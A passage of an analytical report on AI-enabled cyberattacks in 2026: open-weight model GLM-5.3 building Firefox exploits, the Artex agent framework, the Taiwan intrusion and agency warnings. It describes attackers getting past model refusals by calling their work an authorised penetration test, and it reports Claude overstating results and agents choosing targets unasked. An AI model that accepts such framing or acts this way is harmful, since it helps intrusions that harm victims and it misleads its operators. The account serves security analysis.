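Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, because the researchers also had to build a realistic test environment and run preliminary experiments. Once the set-up worked, attacking another version was cheap. An attacker wouldn't need all of that research, but would probably also pay for some failed attempts.

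The six successes are weaker evidence than six attacks on different programs would be, because the versions shared most of their code and the attacks on the most recent ones all combined a flaw from the patch gap with a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in version 159.0 on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make future attacks harder. But the need for a second flaw shows that GLM-5.3 could do more than copy an attack from a published fix. In one attempt, it found a way to alter the browser's memory, discovered that Firefox's other protections still blocked the attack, and added further stages until it worked.

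GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, although Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on that attempt too. They don't think this shows that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Anthropic's reported success with the smaller Flash model may have involved an easier task.

None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the researchers blocked or refused the work, including Zhipu, which had promised screening. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, as many real attackers do. They didn't need to download the weights or remove any refusals.

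The six versions were current for a total of about 40 days, or 6.7 days each on average. An attacker who started on the day a version came out would have had nearly five days to use an attack before the next version if it took two days to develop, and more than six days if it took 12 hours. Some users also install updates late, which gives the attacker more time.

Anthropic had studied the same problem with closed models in June. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* describes the study, which covered Firefox and Windows. The median gap between publication and release was 19 days for the Firefox fixes Anthropic examined. Anthropic considered Firefox close to the best case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically. Companies often take weeks or months to update other software.

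Weekly updates help, but they still leave a gap that an attacker can exploit in a day or two. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to install, moving them from test versions to ordinary users faster, and not publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine them. Open-source projects would find it difficult to keep fixes private, since volunteers normally discuss and test changes in public. Keeping the source code secret also offers limited protection. Anthropic showed that Mythos could work out flaws from finished Windows updates.

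These results complicate the case for giving defenders early access to the best models. Project Glasswing led to thousands of new fixes, and each published fix can help an attacker find the flaw it corrects. Finding a flaw earlier helps defenders if users get the fix quickly, but it may expose users to attack sooner if they don't, particularly now that an open-weight model can build an attack from the fix.

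### Distillation

Open-weight developers may stay close to the frontier partly by training on closed models' outputs, a practice called distillation. Zhipu's attempts to copy Fable and then Opus 4.6 suggest that it considered distillation worthwhile. The evidence for these attempts comes from Anthropic, a competitor, and doesn't show how much the copied answers improved GLM-5.3.

Lambert thinks distillation wasn't the main cause. Zhipu attributed the gain to a larger and more varied set of training tasks and more computing power. Another model's answers don't provide the simulated workspaces or the systems needed to run reinforcement learning at scale. Lambert also reports that American data companies have been selling training material to Chinese developers, which would let those developers buy some of the same workspaces the leading American companies use. The size of that trade is unclear.

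The scores partly support his claim. GLM-5.3 is much better at exploits than Opus 4.6, so it can't have gained all its skill by imitating that model. But distillation might teach a model enough from a stronger model's answers to start succeeding at difficult tasks, and reinforcement learning could then improve it further. Blocking distillation would therefore probably slow some developers without stopping progress like Zhipu's.

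### Computing power and chip controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, where most of the leading open-weight developers are based. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in the 11 November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves Chinese companies with less capacity for large training runs, experiments and serving customers. In June, Pukar Hamal, the head of SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the advanced chips and vast amounts of data needed to build a competitive frontier model.

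Two months later, GLM-5.3 showed how much a developer could do without a new base model. *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (TechBriefly, 2026) reports that its predecessor GLM-5 was trained entirely on Chinese chips from Huawei. Lambert also thinks Zhipu probably uses its computing power far more efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic. The controls may still have an effect, because with more chips Zhipu might have released a better model or released it sooner. Post-training needs computing power too, and will need more if developers keep extending it.

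Chips also limit who can run the finished model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up about 375 gigabytes, more than almost any home computer can hold in memory. An attacker can rent a hosted copy instead, as Epoch AI did, but the hosting company could in principle notice the attack. A model with similar skills that fit on a home computer would remove the need to rent.

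### Release decisions

The published lag also depends on how long each company keeps a finished model to itself. Lambert estimates that Zhipu usually releases a model within days, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If $L$ is the lag between public releases, $h_c$ the time a closed developer holds its model back and $h_o$ the time an open-weight developer does, the lag between the finished models is

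$$L+h_c-h_o.$$

Suppose the public lag is four months, and the closed developer waits three months before releasing a model while the open-weight developer waits half a month. The open-weight developer is then 6.5 months behind in development. If the closed developer started waiting longer, the public lag would shrink even if neither company changed its pace of research.

Waiting longer would have let Zhipu delay attackers only if no other developer had released an equally capable model first. *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank report from June, counted at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and early results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at attacks like those on Firefox. Lambert therefore wants governments or groups of companies to help the whole software industry prepare,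 rather than relying on each developer's restraint.

Three days after Zhipu's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models that are nearly as good at hacking as the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Zhipu replied to such concerns by arguing that open-source maintainers and small security teams need these models as much as large companies do. It offered to scan open-source projects and claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity.

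Zhipu already had a good example from July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards stopped American models from helping. Trusted access programmes could solve that problem for defenders who have already joined, but a company that has just discovered a break-in can't wait for approval. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. But publishing the weights makes the model available to everyone at once, and the developer can't withdraw it if attackers turn out to benefit more.

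## Automated intrusion tools in wide use, August to December 2026

A model needs an agent framework to carry out an intrusion. GTG-1002 had to build its own in 2025, but by the summer of 2026 attackers could download one for free and connect almost any model to it. In November, British and American agencies reported that attackers had used such frameworks against organisations in many sectors.

### Four days in Taiwan

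In early July 2026, hackers used a team of AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems. The Israeli security company Dream obtained the agents' working files and published its findings on 12 August without naming the country. The Financial Times identified it as Taiwan the same day. On 13 August, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies (Focus Taiwan, *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, 2026).

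*Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an archive of 1,395 files recording 12 waves of attacks over roughly four days. Up to eight agents worked at once, each on its own target or technique. They mapped 21 connected systems, got into 85 employees' accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (SecureWorld, 2026) adds that 84 of the 85 accounts then gave access to further internal systems without another login check.

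The agents found predictable passwords, a database that required no login and other well-known kinds of weakness, so they didn't need zero-days. When one route failed, they searched published security research for others, estimated each one's chance of success and concentrated on the most promising. Separate agents checked the results and threw out seven false findings.

In GTG-1002's campaign the year before, Claude often overstated its results and people had to check them. The Taiwan files suggest that agents could now do some of that checking. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT notes that the model behind the attack is unknown, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from the way the framework divided the work.

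Accounts differ on how far the agents got beyond their first targets. Ynetnews' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026) lists the justice ministry and the nuclear safety agency among the targets. Lagonsin writes that the operation "moved into" the nuclear agency and at least seven energy companies, but SecureWorld describes the agents scanning them for weaknesses. The public evidence clearly supports only the scanning, which is much less serious than entering the systems.

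The ministry noticed the activity in July and began issuing advisories on the 20th. It said the affected bodies had successfully "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). The ministry's confirmation makes this case better supported than GTG-1002's campaign, for which Anthropic named no victims. But the detailed figures come from Dream, which works for governments and may win business if they are worried.

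Dream concluded from the files that the operator wrote Chinese. The agents' internal reports used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China, and their analysis of the targets used traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan. Dream didn't link the attack to a state or a known group, and the ministry said only that it came from overseas. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a CNN report, cites experts who suspected the hackers were from China. Language is weak evidence of who gave the orders, since a criminal, a contractor or an intelligence officer could have written the same notes.

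In the same CNN report, Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, said he believed this was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. The ministry instead called it "hybrid", a combination of conventional hacking and AI agents. The agents evidently worked for long periods without step-by-step direction, but people set up the operation. Diana Kelley, head of information security at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that people appeared to have chosen the first targets and objectives. When the models refused to help, the operators presented the attack as an authorised penetration test.

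Another case that summer involved even less human direction. On 30 July, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes, one of the two free frameworks used in Taiwan. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* explains that the hacker sent one instruction through Telegram and left the agent to work. The agent chose a new target by weighing the severity of known flaws against how widely people used each product. It also exposed its own files to the internet by mistake, which gave Unit 42 an unusually complete record.

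### The release and removal of Artex

The Taiwan attackers assembled their system from general-purpose agent software, but Artex, released at about the same time, was ready-made for penetration testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, explains that the user describes a goal in ordinary language and a group of agents turns it into commands and runs them. Artex has no model of its own, so the user connects it to a closed one, such as Claude or GPT, or an open-weight one, such as DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi.

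The FBI alert dates Artex's release on the code-sharing site GitHub to July, while Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August. The FBI also estimates that 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked) it within ten weeks of its release. If those ten weeks ended when the developer removed Artex on 8 October, it came out around 30 July, which is close enough to August to explain the difference.

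The developer, whom The Wall Street Journal identified as a Chinese security engineer, said Artex was for authorised testing and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. But attackers had been using it since at least August, and by October other people had copies. The FBI found modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition called Artex Pro still in circulation. The developer could not recall these, just as Zhipu could not recall the weights of GLM-5.3.

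A framework doesn't need expensive hardware, because it can use a hosted model. The host could cut off an attacker, but attackers chose models that seldom blocked their work. The FBI reports that attacker-controlled copies of Artex mostly used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. It says attackers chose these models because they were capable enough, were cheap, and showed no visible safeguards when users described the work as penetration testing.

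| Attackers | Framework | Model, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan attackers, July | Hermes and OpenClaw | Unknown |
| The hacker in Unit 42's July report | Hermes | DeepSeek |
| Artex users in general, from August | Artex | Mostly DeepSeek Flash |

The FBI's finding probably describes careless attackers better than careful ones, because researchers can examine only the systems they find. Still, it suggests that many attackers weren't waiting for an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview, because an inexpensive model was good enough for the weaknesses they were looking for. GLM-5.3 can't have started the wave, since Axios reported its announcement in the same week as Dream's findings, more than a month after the Taiwan attack.

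### The victims

The FBI reports that financially motivated attackers used Artex to take the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Greig writes that Artex was also implicated in attacks on Japanese financial institutions, and that the attacks caused national scandals in both countries. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a criminal group, Storm-3358, that began using Artex against financial organisations in October.

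The attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing IT systems, potentially affected far more organisations. It was a supply-chain attack, in which intruders compromise a supplier to reach its customers. The intruders used ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service to try to reach more than 2,250 tenants, which are customers' separate areas within a cloud service. Greig reports that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers.

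The number of tenants the attackers got into isn't public, and it may be far lower than 2,250. One version of the FBI's alert states that the attack "enabled access" to the tenants, a claim that Stanton (2026) repeated in *What is ARTEX?* on 17 November. The version in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published two days later, refers instead to "attempted sign-ins", as does Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026).

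Artex was also reportedly behind an October attack that compromised the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Bureau of AI's list of organisations targeted in Artex-linked campaigns also includes Indian financial institutions and the British domain registrar 123 Reg.

These attacks all hit the kind of system Artex is good at finding. The FBI says it does well against neglected systems at the edge of an organisation, such as supplier portals, old services and apps for employees. Large organisations have many of these, and an agent can try them all, even though a human attacker might not think most of them worth the time.

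### Criminals and state hackers with the same tool

Criminals and state hackers began using Artex within months of each other, possibly at the same time. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published on 25 November, names six groups that had used it to speed up work they were already doing, such as studying networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications. Bureau of AI identifies four of them as state-sponsored: Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon from China, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet from North Korea.

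| Users | Apparent purpose | Reported use of Artex |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-3358 | Money | Attacks on the financial sector from October |
| Four Chinese and North Korean groups | State operations | Speeding up existing methods |
| Several groups with links to China, in an Amazon study | Money | Stealing access to AI models |
| Vapor Panda | Not stated | A campaign against more than 200 organisations in October |

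The last entry comes from the security company CrowdStrike, as reported in ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). CrowdStrike uses the name "Panda" for groups it links to China, but a link to a country isn't proof that its government gave the orders. For example, the groups in Amazon's study, which Greig describes, had links to China but appeared to be committing ordinary crime. They stole login credentials for AI models. Attackers had used stolen and resold access before, but these groups used it to run the agents that searched for more credentials. In another campaign in the study, attackers used live deepfakes, fake video generated as the person speaks, to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

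A shared tool also makes attribution harder. Investigators have often relied on custom software to tell groups apart, but finding Artex on a network reveals little about who put it there.

The FBI warns that Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. That may be true, but the public cases are weak evidence for it because most of the groups Microsoft named were already established. These cases show more clearly that skilled attackers could now do more work in the same time. The case of the low-skilled hacker in Addis Ababa is still better evidence about beginners.

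### What a count of consoles measures

Artex users control the tool through a console, and some leave theirs exposed to the internet, where scans can find it. By early November, the security company Censys had found more than 1,600 exposed consoles. ThreatRoundup reports a later count, published by The Hacker News, of 8,427 consoles in scans made between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer had removed Artex from GitHub.

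The larger number covers everything the scans found over almost six months, including consoles that may have been online for only a day. The smaller one seems to cover what Censys could see at about one time, so the two numbers don't show that use grew fivefold in a few weeks.

Neither number is a count of attackers. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) notes that security teams use this kind of software to test their own defences, and researchers install it to study it. Publicity probably led more of them to install it. Google published a warning about Artex on 30 October and the FBI's alert spread widely on social media in mid-November, so thousands of security specialists had a reason to try the tool during the weeks when most of the consoles appeared.

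The number of attackers could also be well below the number of visible consoles or, less probably, above it. Someone who moves to a new rented server every week for six weeks may appear as six consoles, while a group that shares one console appears once. An attacker who keeps the console behind a firewall doesn't appear at all, which is why the FBI thinks the true number of installations is much higher than 1,600.

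Nine in ten consoles appeared after Artex was taken off GitHub, so its removal didn't stop people from getting it.

### Warnings from London and Washington

On 24 November, Britain's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin reports that organisations in several sectors had told the NCSC about incidents involving what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are tools built for legitimate testing that attackers had repurposed. Artex was attracting the most attention, but the NCSC named five others and expected the particular tools in use to change over time.

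The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to free frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An attacker who lost access to one model could therefore easily find another.

None of the weaknesses under attack was new, and the NCSC thought good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also thought the frameworks gave attackers no capability that they couldn't already get. But attackers could now work faster, more cheaply and more thoroughly. An agent could take minutes to find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection between two programs that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

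Because the agents try everything, they create a lot of traffic that defenders can see. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be quieter. The FBI agreed that Artex was noisy but pointed out that noticing an attack doesn't help much if it ends before anyone can respond. Some Artex users had gone from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. A ShinyHunters affiliate using Claude had been about as fast, but with Artex a small group could try this against many organisations at once.

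Six days after the NCSC's findings, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. Like the NCSC, it found that the frameworks had changed only the speed and scale of attackers' work, not their techniques or the flaws they exploited. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had been affected, according to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026).

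This is some of the best evidence that use had become common. CISA helps victims directly, so it doesn't depend on a model developer noticing misuse, and unlike a security company, it has no product to sell. But "numerous" could mean 20 incidents or 2,000, and the NCSC's "marked rise" is just as hard to quantify.

CISA gave mostly familiar advice, telling organisations to take systems offline if they don't need to be online, install updates promptly, use phishing-resistant logins and divide networks so that an intruder can't reach everything. It also told them to watch for sudden bursts of activity and to rehearse their response. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that the next day FBI director Kash Patel promoted Countershift, the bureau's own six-step plan for organisations.

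On 5 December, the FBI extended its warning from Artex to the whole class of tools. It said attackers had been using them against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. According to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, the announcement named no victims. It listed 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks, but cloud companies reassign such addresses, so blocking them could cut off innocent users. The FBI wanted organisations to let software isolate systems and cancel stolen credentials automatically, and have staff review these actions afterwards.

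The American warnings call the agents "super intelligence", or SI. Constantin explains that US agencies now use this label for AI in general, so it doesn't mean the agents were unusually clever.

The FBI issued its first alert in the same week that outages hit Microsoft, American banks and air traffic. Some people connected the two, but an FBI official said they appeared to be unrelated, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026).

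### Japan's breach reports

The sharpest published rise in breach reports was in Japan. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month. The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52.

The timing fits the spread of the frameworks. Marchive (2026) writes in *La vague de l'AI agentique offensive s'étend* that the wave of attacks with tools such as Artex appeared in Asia in September and then spread. Attackers had also used Artex against Japanese financial institutions, so AI agents probably account for at least some of the reports.

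The number of breaches that involved AI is much less certain. Nippon.com says only that many are thought to have involved it, which is weaker evidence than an investigation of each breach. A single break-in at a shared supplier can also lead dozens of its customers to file reports, so reports can rise faster than attacks. The figures are good evidence that something changed in Japan that autumn, but they don't show how much of the change was due to AI.

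### From release to abuse to warning

Because Artex was free to everyone from its first day, defenders had no preparation window. The adoption lag was also very short, though its exact length depends on when in July or August the developer released Artex and when in August the abuse began.

| Interval | If released in July | If released in August |
|---|---|---|
| Release to first known abuse | At most two months | Less than one month |
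| First known abuse to Google's warning, 30 October | Two to three months | Two to three months |
| First known abuse to the FBI's alert, 13 November | 74 to 104 days | 74 to 104 days |
| Release to the FBI's alert | 105 to 135 days | 74 to 104 days |

If the release was around 30 July, the abuse began within about a month. The FBI dates the abuse to "at least" August, so it may have started earlier, which would mean a shorter adoption lag and a longer wait for a warning.

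Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), the 30 October warning, included advice on repairing and protecting systems. By then Artex had been off GitHub for three weeks. Organisations that waited for the FBI lost at least ten weeks while attackers were already using the tool. This delay was probably longer than the time attackers took to start using it, which is a problem for any plan that relies on warning defenders once abuse appears.

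For a rough comparison, GTG-1002 began its campaign three to four months after the general release of Claude Code and spent part of that time building its framework. An Artex user could skip that step. Suppose that building a framework takes three months, and choosing targets and setting everything up takes another week. Fifty groups working separately would each need about 14 weeks. If one of them published its framework, the other 49 could use it, and the typical adoption lag would fall to one week with no change in the models.

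When a developer releases a better model, an Artex user can switch to it by changing a setting, so every improvement in a cheap model immediately improves thousands of existing installations. Attackers who already have a working framework could therefore adopt later models with almost no delay.

A good framework can also make a new capability available without a new model, which changes the date from which the adoption lag is measured. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested their own framework, ARTEMIS, alongside six existing agents and ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. In this Stanford experiment, which Congress had heard about, ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. ARTEMIS ran several agents together and wrote new instructions for them as they worked, much as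 the Taiwan attackers' system later divided its work.

Part of the apparent speed-up since 2025, including the short lag for Artex, may come from investigators noticing abuse sooner rather than attackers starting sooner. Artex sometimes leaves its own name in the records of the systems it attacks, which makes it easy to recognise. Earlier attackers who wrote private software or typed requests into a chatbot left no such label.

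### What people still did

Someone has to choose a goal for Artex, connect a model and pay for it, or steal the means of paying. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of the FBI's December announcement, people still picked the targets and supervised the attacks. In Taiwan, people also made up the story about an authorised test. Agents mostly took over the slow work in the middle of an attack, such as searching for weaknesses, trying them one after another and working out where each success might lead.

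GTG-1002's operators approved each move from one stage of the attack to the next, but by the summer of 2026 some attackers no longer did this. The hacker in Unit 42's report gave one instruction and let the agent choose further targets. This takes less effort but gives the operator less control. The agent may attack a victim the operator would have avoided, and in that case it revealed the whole operation by exposing its files. State services have more to lose from such mistakes, which may be why the established groups Microsoft describes use Artex to speed up their existing work rather than handing the work over.

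In May 2025, the NCSC judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. The attacks of late 2026 came close to full automation, but they were advanced only in how they were organised. They succeeded through weak passwords, forgotten systems and missing login checks. The forecast therefore hasn't clearly failed, but organisations with these weaknesses were still exposed to less advanced attacks.

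## Whether the predicted harm followed by December 2026

By December 2026 attackers were using AI agents against organisations in many countries, mostly by exploiting weak passwords and neglected systems. Some people had predicted much worse in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. They thought a model that good at finding and exploiting flaws would do enormous damage if attackers obtained it. Testing their forecasts requires knowing whether attackers had such a model by December and how long the damage would take to become visible.

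### The forecasts of April

Nathan Lambert collected three of the forecasts on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, it said it expected such capabilities to spread before long and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Two days later the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Mythos would give attackers zero-day exploits for "essentially all the software on Earth" and that the result "would be chaos". On 10 April Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model.

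None of these statements included a date or a measure of harm. Anthropic's is almost impossible to refute because Anthropic said only what could happen. Wiblin and Mowshowitz made stronger claims, but these were about what attackers would do with Mythos at that moment, when software makers had fixed few of the flaws it could find.

As far as the public knows, attackers had no comparable model until Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. By then the largest software companies had spent months on repairs. If there were few serious attacks that autumn, it could therefore mean either that the forecasters had exaggerated or that the head start had given defenders enough time.

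### Lambert's argument and "Black October"

A few weeks before his October post, Lambert had argued that people who warned about open-weight models had made a falsifiable prediction and were on course to be wrong. In his view, GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures" and anyone had been able to download it for more than a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. He suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected that there would have been more attacks, but that the release would have sped up existing trouble rather than started a new kind.

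A run of critical flaws in widely used software followed, including PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service where companies store and manage their code. People began calling this period "Black October". On 29 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because hackers were suspected of stealing billions. Lambert gave the Binance case little weight, since thieves had been robbing cryptocurrency companies for years. He also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain, and he took that strain as a sign that the system was working.

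On 30 October, Lambert still largely stood by his argument, but he was "nervous about it" and said he wasn't a security expert. He regretted not defining "fine". He now described a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable expense, and he gave more credit to the AI safety researchers who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe. He wrote that the chaos had so far affected only people who run large digital products, though that could change.

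This brings him close to Mowshowitz, whose forecast he called more reasonable than the other two. They still disagree, mostly about whether to call months of emergency repairs "chaos". Wiblin's "disaster" is a stronger claim, and nothing in Black October confirms it. The name refers mainly to disclosures, and a disclosed flaw harms nobody until someone exploits it. Lambert also did not show that anyone had used GLM-5.3 to find the flaws. Defenders with closed models were also searching harder than ever, and disclosures would surge in the same way if they succeeded.

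### Whether GLM-5.3 was a fair test

The phrase "by all measures" was too strong. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index and in Anthropic's exploit tests, but it was well behind the later Mythos 5 and failed against Chrome. If Mythos Preview would have caused a disaster through software of ordinary difficulty, GLM-5.3 should have been able to cause most of it, but its release had not yet really tested whether the danger lay in the hardest targets.

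The other problem is that only 99 days passed between the release of the weights and 5 December. The espionage group GTG-1002 struck three to four months after Claude Code's general release, and Anthropic took another two months to disclose the campaign. A group that downloaded GLM-5.3 on the first day and worked at the same pace might not appear in any public report until early 2027.

Suppose that a disaster, if one is coming, takes six months on average to become public, with the same chance of emerging in any week. An observer who started out thinking it as likely as not should, after $t$ quiet months, put its probability at

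$$\frac{e^{-t/6}}{1+e^{-t/6}}.$$

That is 46% after one month and 37% after 99 days. The six-month figure is invented, but with any similar figure, the absence of the predicted harm when Lambert first wrote should have changed people's minds very little.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) still found no rise in exploitation to match the large number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-enabled attacks that had already begun in September. These reports are compatible, because AI-enabled attacks can increase more slowly than the discovery of flaws.

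The NCSC's yearly figures can't yet show whether the predicted harm followed, because they cover a year that ended about three days after the GLM-5.3 weights came out. The NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports in the year to 31 August 2026 and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*.

Visible damage is also a poor measure of what state hackers do, because a spy who gets into a power company may want to stay there unnoticed for years. Computer Weekly reported that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in a lecture that hostile states were behind three-quarters of the past year's attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure.

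Attacks with Artex and similar frameworks caused harm that autumn. However, most of the attackers whose models are known used cheaper models than GLM-5.3 and exploited weaknesses that didn't require Mythos-level skill. Those attacks support the prediction that AI would make intrusions more common, but they are little evidence of what happens when criminals can write exploits as well as Mythos Preview. No public evidence ties the mid-November technology outages to AI attacks, so they are not evidence on either question.

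### From a working exploit to damage

Lambert used Epoch AI's Firefox study to explain why better exploits might not lead directly to disaster. An attacker with a working exploit would still have to set up a malicious web page and get the right people to visit it. Most attacks require several steps like these, and AI models help much more with some than with others.

| Step | How much models help, on the public evidence |
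|---|---|
| Find a flaw | A great deal, especially where the source code is public |
| Write a reliable exploit | A great deal since April 2026 |
| Reach the victim | A lot with exposed systems, which agents can find by scanning; less clearly when a person must be deceived |
| Avoid being stopped | Little with hiding, but a lot with finishing before anyone responds |
| Reach the systems that matter | Increasingly, in networks with few active defenders |
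| Turn access into money or disruption | Some, by sorting stolen data and writing demands; little with moving the money |
| Overcome the victim's recovery | Little evidence either way |

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the company Irregular, reports uneven progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It also scored higher on simulated network attacks (100%, up from 94%), but barely higher on evading detection (52%, up from 51%).

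Many attacks don't need an exploit. The NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on an application open to the internet, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. Phishing and stolen logins work even against perfectly maintained software, and a model that writes excellent exploits adds little for an attacker who already has the password. Martin reports that when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, they too mostly used basic means, such as exposed login details.

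An attacker's other limits matter more once exploits are easy to get. Suppose a gang can break into five companies a month and has enough people to negotiate with 20. A model that lets it break into 500 would only quadruple its extortion attempts, to 20 a month. To make use of the other 480 break-ins, the gang would have to automate its negotiations or sell the access to other criminals. GTG-2002 had already started automating this work in 2025, when it had Claude set its ransoms.

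Serious damage was possible long before Mythos, and some attackers already had the will and skill to attempt it on a large scale. Jaguar Land Rover, the car maker, reported about £196 million in direct costs from an attack in 2025, and the NCSC believes the attack helped hold British growth to 0.1% in the third quarter. In December that year, attackers targeted Poland's energy grid. Constantin reports that Britain and the European Union blamed Russia's security service, the FSB, and that the NCSC said 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had worked. Better models could let more attackers succeed, or let them try more often, even if the individual attacks look no different.

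### The NCSC on who gains first

In September the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now. He started from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems while defenders have political ones.

According to Martin, Chismon argues first that attackers get clearer feedback than defenders. An agent can see whether an exploit worked and try again if it didn't, but a defender often can't tell whether a quiet network is safe or already contains an intruder who is keeping still. Failure also does more harm to defenders. An attacker whose attempt fails has usually lost only some time, whereas a defender's bad fix to a live system can cut off every employee who works from home. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down.

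The argument is persuasive for defensive agents that act on their own. It applies less to finding flaws, where a defender gets much the same feedback as an attacker. A British government project called DROMOS used frontier models to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks. Officials planned a four-week pilot, then extended the work to live systems, where it found hundreds of possible problems, some critical. Someone still had to fix them, and the political problems Chismon describes arise at that stage.

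Chismon recommended starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports. For anything riskier, the NCSC suggests considering how far an automated action reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether anyone can undo it. In December, the FBI advised letting software isolate systems automatically. Staff can undo this by reconnecting a system, but a hospital might not be able to wait for them to do so.

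The NCSC was more optimistic about the longer term. In its annual review, published on 3 November, it expected defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own their systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. It warned that they would need investment and clear direction to benefit. According to Martin, the government had set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive agents, and £70 million for a centre that will search for weaknesses across the economy. Neither was likely to protect many organisations within the months that worried Horne, who warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents caused by old weaknesses that AI had made easy to find.

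### The assessment to 2028

The NCSC also extended its forecasts by a year. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* looks ahead to 2028 and draws on both classified intelligence and public sources, so outsiders can't check all of the reasoning. The NCSC published its main expectations in the annual review and in Horne's lecture. The probabilities below come from its usual scale.

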